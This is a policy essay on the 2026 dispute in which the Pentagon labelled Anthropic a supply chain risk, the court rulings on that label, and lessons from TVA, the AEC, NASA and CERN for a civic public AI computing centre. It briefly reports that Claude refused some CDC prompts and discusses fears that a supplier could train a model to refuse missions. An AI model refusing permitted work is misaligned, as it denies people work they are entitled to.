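In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of sensitive military systems, or that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its limits on use. In a reply quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Anthropic called these threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential.

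Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon argued that a supplier able to change its product's behaviour is a security risk. A rifle manufacturer has no say in how the army uses a rifle once it is sold, but an AI company trains every new version of its model, and nobody can fully predict what a model will do by inspecting it. A company that objected to certain missions might train the next version to refuse them, and soldiers might find out during an operation.

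Under Secretary Emil Michael made this case in a four-page memo, and he had some evidence. According to him, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had also found that Claude refused some of its prompts.

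Michael's case also has a democratic side. Americans elect a president to command the armed forces, but they never chose Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to decide which military uses of AI are acceptable. Anyone who worries about private AI power should take this point seriously, even if they like the limits Amodei wanted.

The evidence for sabotage was much weaker than the general argument. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation. Anthropic cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The risk is real, but every outside supplier creates it. Better testing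 and a choice of suppliers would reduce it, as would a government model if the government could build a good enough one.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, and had given it no proper chance to respond first. The law Hegseth had used concerns adversaries who might sabotage a military system, and Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here". Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but found that it could not use national security as an excuse to retaliate against a critic. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order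 to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a broader law from 2018, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive. Testing one version would not remove the risk, because the Pentagon would need later versions and Anthropic would train those too. Katsas also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

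Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly stated its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. This is a serious problem with the majority's reading, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and a defence secretary could probably designate any of them. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer had suggested at a hearing in May that the Pentagon could simply not buy the product if it didn't like it.

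In April the appeals court had already shown wartime caution by refusing to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Those judges had a named plaintiff, a published order and a largely public record. Judges asked to restrain a classified AGI project would have less information and even more reason to defer.

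On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by mid-November. Morse thinks it will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

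### Who restrained whom?

Anthropic did not restrain the Pentagon much. It refused to approve two uses of its own model, and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the Pentagon could look for another supplier, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break. A company's limits bind the state only if its competitors insist on the same limits or its product is much better than theirs.

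The government restrained Anthropic more effectively, since other companies could see how they might be penalised for refusing. Judge Lin reduced the penalty considerably, but the surviving designation still bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems.

Neither court decided whether the armed forces may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, but Amodei objected that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. Congress could change the law. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used, and would have the democratic authority that a company's terms of service lack. But Congress had little information to work with in this dispute. Hegseth wrote to several of its committees about the designation without describing what milder measures he had considered.

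The dispute would have gone differently under other forms of public control. If Sanders's commission had held half of Anthropic's votes, it might have defended the company's limits, or the president's nominees might have pressed the board to drop them. If the government had owned Claude outright, there would have been no company to bring a lawsuit. Judge Lin's 59-page order quotes private emails and describes Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, and the public can read it because Anthropic was a separate company with its own lawyers. Engineers at a classified government laboratory who objected to the same uses could resign or complain to an inspector general, but the public might never learn what their objections were.

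## What has kept public programmes civic, and what would do so for AI?

Four public programmes of the twentieth century faced military demand or a national race. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both did much defence work. NASA stayed civilian, but its funding depended on a national race. CERN, the European physics laboratory, has kept out of military work since 1954. Their founding rules explain part of the difference, and some of those rules would suit a public AI programme.

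### Electricity for farms and bomb factories

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the law that created TVA in May 1933. He wanted a public corporation to bring cheap electricity to a poor region and serve as a model for challenging the private power companies. According to *Power and Politics in the Tennessee Valley* (Neuburger, 2024), most of the law concerned rivers, farming and regional development, and electricity was a supplement. When TVA sold its surplus power, it had to favour states, towns and non-profit cooperatives over private companies.

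The law also provided for defence. TVA took over a dam and two nitrate plants at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, which the government had started building during the First World War to supply explosives. The opening section of the law, reprinted in DocsTeach's *Tennessee Valley Authority Act of 1933* (1933), mentions national defence before agriculture or flood control. Other clauses, in govinfo's text, required TVA to keep a nitrate plant ready to make explosives. They also let the government take over TVA's property in a war, or in a national emergency that Congress had declared, if it paid fair damages.

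According to TVA, about three-quarters of its power went to war industries such as aluminium plants and aircraft factories during the Second World War. The War Department revealed in 1945 that this electricity supply was the main reason it had chosen Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for part of the atomic bomb project.

The Korean War brought a second surge in defence demand for TVA's electricity. Uranium enrichment, which increases the share of atoms that can sustain a chain reaction, used enormous amounts of power. TVA began building its Kingston plant in 1951 to supply Oak Ridge, and its Shawnee plant mainly served defence demand, particularly from the AEC's enrichment works at Paducah, Kentucky (TVA's history of the site). By the mid-1950s, defence plants, chiefly the AEC's, were using roughly half of TVA's electricity.

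The government did not need the takeover clause to get this electricity, and could not have used it, because President Truman had declared an emergency over Korea but Congress had declared neither war nor an emergency. Instead, the AEC signed a contract with TVA in 1950 and another with a group of private utilities across the Ohio River, as Time reported. A rule against seizure does not prevent the government from becoming a very large customer.

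Defence demand made TVA bigger without taking power away from farms and towns. Congress appropriated more than $1 billion for TVA between 1950 and 1954, almost all of it for new coal-fired plants (TVA). But defence demand also helped turn an authority for developing a river valley into a company that burned coal.

TVA, which Roosevelt had created to challenge monopolies, later became one itself. This had little to do with defence, and TVA had no shareholders demanding it. In 1959 Congress stopped paying for the power programme, told TVA to borrow money and repay it from electricity sales, and barred it from supplying customers outside its existing territory. Neuburger argues that TVA's survival then depended on keeping the customers it had. Its debt peaked at $27.4 billion in 1997. Since 2019 it has offered local utilities contracts that renew every year and require 20 years' notice to leave.

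### Civilian control of the atom

In 1946 Congress transferred the atomic programme from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), run by five civilian commissioners. The law directed atomic energy towards public welfare, a higher standard of living and world peace, but only "so far as practicable", as Time quoted it in 1953, and made defence the "paramount objective". Time concluded that the programme's chief product since 1946 had been a growing stockpile of bombs.

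The accounts that the Atomic Energy Commission (1957) sent to Congress support that judgement.

| AEC operating costs | Fiscal year 1950 | Fiscal year 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear materials | $169 million (41%) | $1,010 million (63%) |
| Weapons | $112 million (27%) | $281 million (17%) |
| Reactor development | $32 million (8%) | $177 million (11%) |
| Research in physical sciences, biology and medicine | $50 million (12%) | $81 million (5%) |
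| Everything else | $53 million (13%) | $59 million (4%) |
| Total | $415 million | $1,608 million |

Nuclear materials and weapons together rose from 68% of the total to 80%. These figures slightly overstate the military share, since some of the material went to civilian reactors and research. But reactor development was partly military too. At the end of 1956, the government was planning 23 military power reactors and five civilian power experiments.

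Spending on scientific research grew by 63% over those six years, but research's share of the budget fell by more than half. A cancer researcher with an AEC grant could have seen her funding rise every year and had no reason to complain.

The law had also given civilians custody of finished weapons. *Atomic Shield*, the official history by Hewlett and Duncan, records that Truman departed from this arrangement in spring 1951, during the Korean War, when he sent the nuclear cores of nine bombs to the air force. The transfer was legal because the 1946 act let the president order it. Civilians ran the AEC, but mainly to make weapons, and the president set their production targets.

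### A civilian agency in a race

Congress created NASA in 1958, nine months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The law dedicated American space activities to peaceful purposes and required NASA to share its findings as widely as practicable. It left weapons and military operations to the Pentagon and had the president decide which agency got a disputed project.

This worked partly because the Pentagon did not have to rely on NASA. It kept its own rockets, and a separate secret agency ran the spy satellites.

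In November 1962 President Kennedy told NASA's head, James Webb, that he was "not that interested in space" and that the spending made sense only as a way to beat the Soviets. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966 and had fallen to about 1% by 1975, and the agency cancelled three planned Moon landings.

Once the space race ended, NASA needed new allies for its next big project, the space shuttle. It won the air force's support partly by giving the shuttle a cargo bay long enough for military satellites. In the 1980s and early 1990s shuttles flew secret missions for the Pentagon, though Congress had not changed NASA's purpose. The race had made NASA hurry, but the agency moved closer to the military because the race money ended. This fits well with Selznick's theory of co-optation, in which organisations drift towards whoever they depend on.

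### CERN's convention

According to Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, CERN came out of two post-war ambitions. Scientists wanted ways to acquire large equipment and statesmen wanted projects on which European countries could visibly work together, and neither aim required CERN to win a competition.

CERN's founding treaty is the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). Under Article II, the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The same article limits CERN to particle physics and closely related cooperation. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. Each member pays according to its national income.

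Any amendment to the convention's military clause needs written acceptance from every member state, so a single government can block it. Members have amended the convention, notably to allow a second laboratory, but they have not changed the military clause. Its wording in the text that Slovenia ratified in 2025 (Uradni list (2025), the country's official gazette) is the same as the original in the British treaty series (FCDO (1960)).

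Politics still affects who may work at CERN. In 2024 the laboratory ended its cooperation with Russia because of the war in Ukraine, and hundreds of scientists at Russian institutes lost their access.

### What made the difference

| | TVA | AEC | NASA | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purpose | Regional development and national defence | Defence first, public welfare where practicable | Peaceful uses of space, with weapons left to the Pentagon | Pure research, with no military work |
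| Who paid? | Congress, then electricity customers | Congress | Congress, most generously during the race | Member states, by national income |
| Who used it? | Local utilities and industry, then defence plants on a large scale | Mainly the armed forces | Scientists and its own engineers, later also the Pentagon | Mostly university physicists |
| How secret was it? | Open, with some secret customers | Very | Mostly open, apart from some shuttle flights | Results published |
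| Could one state change the rules alone? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

CERN's rules are very good, but nobody has tested them hard, so they may not be why it stayed civic. High-energy physics has produced few things an army would want, and members that wanted nuclear weapons built them in their own national programmes. Frontier AI is useful to armies, spies and hospitals, so an AI laboratory with CERN's convention would face much more pressure.

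NASA is a better test, since a rocket that can put a person in orbit can also carry a bomb. Its example suggests that a civic programme is most likely to stay civic when the military has a programme of its own. A defence ministry with plenty of computers would make fewer demands on a public AI centre, though this would do nothing to slow a race.

A purpose clause does little to keep a programme civic if it already includes defence. TVA and the AEC could both serve the bomb programme without abandoning their founding laws. TVA's later history is also a warning against trying to protect a computing centre by making it fund itself. Such a centre would avoid the annual budget fight but would have to please its best-paying customers, who might be AI companies or a defence ministry.

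### Purpose and control

A purpose clause in a statute mainly stops gradual drift, because officials who want to use the machines for something else must explain how it fits. It works much better as a prohibition than as a list of good aims. A centre "for science, prosperity and security" can do almost anything, while a clause saying it "may not develop weapons" at least gives its lawyers a reason to say no. But a tightly drafted clause might exclude a few worthwhile uses, because nobody can foresee them all.

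A purpose clause also needs someone who can enforce it. In 1939 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by private utilities to most of TVA's power programme because they had no legal right to be free of competition, as Neuburger explains. A court might also dismiss a case brought by researchers who lost their computing time to a weapons project, unless the statute gave them a right to sue. Even then, the legislature could suspend the clause, perhaps in a few lines of a defence bill.

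A separate agency protects against a different risk, that of a department quietly reassigning its own resources. NAIRR has this protection from the Energy Department because it is under the National Science Foundation, while the open-science supercomputers that share a department with Genesis do not. Separation costs money, because the new agency needs its own buildings, lawyers and security staff, and it may lack powerful supporters when budgets are tight.

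Formal independence can also be lost quickly. In 2025 President Trump dismissed enough of TVA's directors to leave its board without a quorum. He used his ordinary power to remove board members, not an emergency power. A president who wanted a computing centre to cooperate could remove its directors in the same way and wait for their replacements.

### Secrecy and publication

Banning classified work would do more than any other single rule to keep a secret frontier project out of a public AI programme. It would also protect foreign students and academics without clearances, who are usually the first to lose access when a site becomes secure. Universities have some experience of this. MIT gave up its Instrumentation Laboratory in 1973 after protests over its work on missile guidance. The laboratory became an independent organisation and still works for the military, so the decision had much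 less effect on American missiles than on MIT.

A centre that bans classified work has to leave some of the most important AI safety tests to another laboratory. These tests check whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and the correct answers are secret. The centre also gives up defence money, which may be the easiest money to get.

Governments can get around a ban on classified work without repealing it. An agency could call its project "commercially confidential", or leave it unclassified and ask everyone involved to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The ban should therefore cover any project whose user and general purpose the centre is not allowed to publish. It would still permit research on private medical records, because the centre could disclose that a hospital was studying cancer scans.

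Publication duties vary in strictness. The least strict requires a centre to list who used its machines, for how long and for what. This takes almost no effort and would expose most of the drift described so far. A stricter duty requires users to publish their findings, as at CERN. The strictest also requires them to publish model weights, which prevents a government from keeping a decisive lead because everyone gets the model at the same time.

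But CERN publishes measurements of particles, which nobody can use as a weapon. A capable enough model might help a terrorist on the day it is released, and no one can recall the copies. A sensible charter would make the usage records compulsory and let an independent panel delay the release of dangerous weights. That exception is a weak point, because a government that wanted to keep a model to itself would also call it dangerous, and the claim might be true.

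The experience of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) suggests that secrecy spreads well beyond weapons and takes a long time to undo. The AEC declassified nearly all the information that industry needed for peaceful uses only in December 1956, ten years after the law promised benefits to the public. By then 1,145 companies and individuals held permits to read classified technical research. The AEC published detailed accounts every year, but for security reasons it left out substantial stocks of "certain products", and its auditors did not check the quantities of nuclear material in production. In an emergency, an AI centre's reports could likewise cover everything except its most important project.

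### Who gets the machines

Guaranteeing outside users a share of a centre's compute stops other projects there from displacing them. If researchers are entitled to 70% of the time, a large government project cannot take half. Such a guarantee can waste computing time, since some machines may stand idle when researchers don't need them. A scientist with one very large project may also have to wait.

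The AEC's research budget shows the difference between guaranteeing researchers a fixed amount and guaranteeing them a share. A guaranteed dollar amount would still have let their share fall from 12% to 5%. Guaranteeing only the share would have protected research well in the 1950s, but would have cut it whenever the whole budget shrank. A charter could guarantee both, for example 70% of computing time and at least 100 million chip-hours a year. Neither guarantee helps if the government builds a secret centre ten times the size and sends all the new chips there.

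A legal preference gives weaker protection than a guaranteed share. TVA's law put towns and cooperatives ahead of private companies, but it did not reserve a fixed quantity of power for them. They did well because Congress kept paying for new power plants. A public computing centre could not count on supply growing this way when chips were scarce, particularly if its supplier had to fill a priority defence order first.

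Limits on the scale of training address the temptation to build ever larger models. Suppose a centre allows each project at most 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. At about 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. The largest possible training run is then

2,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

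Engineers commonly estimate the operations a training run needs by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model learns from). The larger version of Apertus, the Swiss public model, has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The limit would therefore allow a model of about that size while keeping the centre below 10²⁵ operations, the point at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks.

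This limit rules out a public option that competes with the best private models, so people who want one would dislike it. Safety researchers who need a frontier model would have to get access to a private one. The limit would also become less effective over time, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. A determined agency could evade it by splitting one training run into several "projects", or by starting the run at the centre and finishing it elsewhere.

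A public centre that reserves computing capacity for testing private models can do useful work at the frontier without building a frontier model. Britain's AI Security Institute has had priority on public machines for this kind of work. A reserve would prevent a centre from dropping the tests whenever its own research needed more chips. The reserved capacity would probably stand idle between major releases, though the centre could lend it out for short jobs.

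Companies would want their weights and trade secrets protected, so some of this work could not be fully open. In an emergency, it could also shift from testing models to developing attacks with them, because people who know how to find out whether a model can break into a power grid know most of what they need to make it do so. If a defence ministry borrowed the testers and their chips, the centre might still record the work as testing.

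### Several owners

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different institutions. Since 2018 the European research network CLAIRE has campaigned for a shared public facility that academics could use. The Centre for Future Generations published a blueprint in 2025 for a much larger European institution that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a highly secure Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation permitted to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on developing it elsewhere.

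CLAIRE's idea is the closest to the real CERN. The consortium would share CERN's multinational ownership but not its openness, and it would need strong inspectors to stop members from running secret projects at home. It could still do more than the others to end a race, because it aims to replace the competing laboratories. In the 2013 race model, this would reduce the number of teams to one, whereas an open European laboratory that tried to catch up with America would add another.

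Multinational ownership can stop one government from using a civic programme for its own ends, but how well it does so depends on the voting rules. CERN requires every member to accept an amendment to its convention, but only two-thirds of members to approve a new programme within its existing purpose. Under the same rules, one government in a 20-member AI organisation could block a change to a ban on military work. But if the convention said only that the organisation should "advance European AI", 14 governments could approve a race to the frontier without amending it.

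The EU's computing programmes also have many owners, but in 2025 lawmakers used ordinary legislation to open one of the programmes' main funding sources to dual-use projects. Shared ownership was not enough to prevent this without a rule letting each owner veto such a change.

Vetoes slow an organisation down. CERN's council recommended its main amendments in December 1967, and they came into force in January 1971. The best AI model in the world can become obsolete in three years. Members may also argue about where to put the machines and whose companies get the contracts.

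An emergency in one country gives that country no right to take over the whole organisation, but the host country has physical control. It could cut off the electricity or send soldiers, whatever immunities it had promised. A country that supplies chips could withhold them, as America could do to a European laboratory by changing its export rules. A member that disliked the restrictions could also leave and withdraw its contribution. Spain left CERN in 1969, for financial reasons, and came back in 1983. The rules would still apply if a country that paid a quarter of the budget left, but the laboratory might not survive the loss of funding.

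### A charter under pressure

Imagine a public computing centre in the United States with 20,000 H100 chips. Congress has given it this charter:

1. The centre provides computing for research, education and public services. It may not develop weapons or try to build the world's most capable AI model.
2. An independent board runs the centre. No department may tell it who gets machine time.
3. The centre accepts no project whose user and general purpose it may not publish.
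4. Independent reviewers give 70% of machine time to outside researchers. Public bodies that test AI models get 10%. The director allocates the other 20%.
5. Every month the centre publishes a list of users, their purposes and the time they used.
6. No project may use more than 2,000 chips at once or run for more than 90 days. Related projects count as one.
7. Only Congress may suspend these rules, by a recorded vote that names the clauses and expires after 90 days. Whoever takes machine time under such a vote must pay for it, and users who lose time get it back. No other emergency power or priority order applies to the centre.

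One Monday the Pentagon asks for 10,000 chips for six months. It says it must train a secret model because a foreign laboratory has made a sudden advance.

The purpose clause does not settle the matter. The Pentagon replies that it is doing research, that the model is not a weapon and that it only wants to match the foreign system. The board cannot check these claims or apply the clause without knowing what the model is for, and the Pentagon is keeping that secret.

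The second clause prevents the Pentagon from ordering the board to agree, but the Pentagon can still ask, and the president can call the chairwoman. If the president may dismiss board members at will, the clause might be effective for only a few days.

The third clause makes the board's decision much easier. The Pentagon will not let the centre publish the project's general purpose, so the centre cannot accept the project. The board does not have to decide whether the model is a weapon or whether the foreign advance is real. The monthly list in the fifth clause leads to the same result.

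Researchers have 14,000 chips and the testers have 2,000, which leaves the director with 4,000. Even if she gave the Pentagon all of them, it would be 6,000 short of the 10,000 it wants. The sixth clause limits the Pentagon further, to 2,000 chips for half the time it wants. The Pentagon offers to divide the work into five projects, but the charter counts related projects as one.

The government could now try a priority order under the Defense Production Act. Without the explicit exemption in the last sentence of its charter, the centre would have only a few arguments against such an order. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order for a service it does not perform, and the centre has never run classified work. That argument might succeed against an ordinary order, but the president also has a broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities for national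 defence. The exemption is a far better protection, although government lawyers would certainly look for a way around it.

That leaves Congress. Suppose both chambers believe the Pentagon and vote to suspend clauses 3 to 6 for 90 days. The Pentagon takes the director's 4,000 chips and 6,000 of the researchers' 14,000, so the researchers lose 540,000 chip-days over that period. If the director later makes up the loss from her own 4,000 chips, it will take her 135 days. The Pentagon needs six months, so it must return for a second vote, when members can ask what the first 90 days achieved.

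The centre also has no guarded rooms or separate networks, and many of its engineers have no clearance, so preparing half the building for secret work could easily take longer than 90 days. The Pentagon would probably do better to rent chips from a cloud company that already has secure data centres. This would not prevent the secret model or slow the race, but the researchers would keep their machines.

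The charter would still allow a quick response to some emergencies, but it would make one difficult if nobody outside the government were allowed to examine the emergency. In March 2020, American government laboratories, universities and companies pooled supercomputers for Covid-19 research and announced many of the projects publicly. A similar request would meet the charter's purpose and publication clauses, and the director could start the work the same afternoon on up to 2,000 chips.

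Whether that is wise depends on how often such emergencies are real. If the foreign advance were as dangerous as the Pentagon believed, a week's delay in Congress could be harmful. But the government would have other computers, and the "missile gap", another secret emergency, turned out not to exist.

### Signs an outsider could see

Journalists and researchers would probably not hear about a request like the Pentagon's, at least at first, but they could watch for smaller changes. Each has innocent explanations (NAIRR's secure section, for example, was for medical data), so several together are much stronger evidence than one.

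- The usage report arrives late, or a category such as "other government work" grows from 2% to 15% without any explanation.
- Researchers wait longer for machine time although the centre has bought more chips.
- Job advertisements start to require security clearances, or the centre invites builders to bid for a guarded computer room. Construction contracts are often public long before the project they are for.
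- The application form asks about nationality, or gives extra points for "strategic relevance".
- An amendment to the centre's charter appears in a defence bill instead of a science bill.
- Board members leave before their terms end, and their successors come from defence agencies or from companies that supply the centre.
- Published work declines. If the centre doubles its computing power and its users produce fewer papers, datasets and open models than before, somebody else may be using the machines.

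Electricity use offers a rough check on the rest. A busy H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its servers and cooling, so the centre in the example would need about 28 megawatts at full load. If the published list accounted for only 60% of the machine time while the local utility was still delivering close to 28 megawatts, about 8,000 chips would be working for users not on the list.
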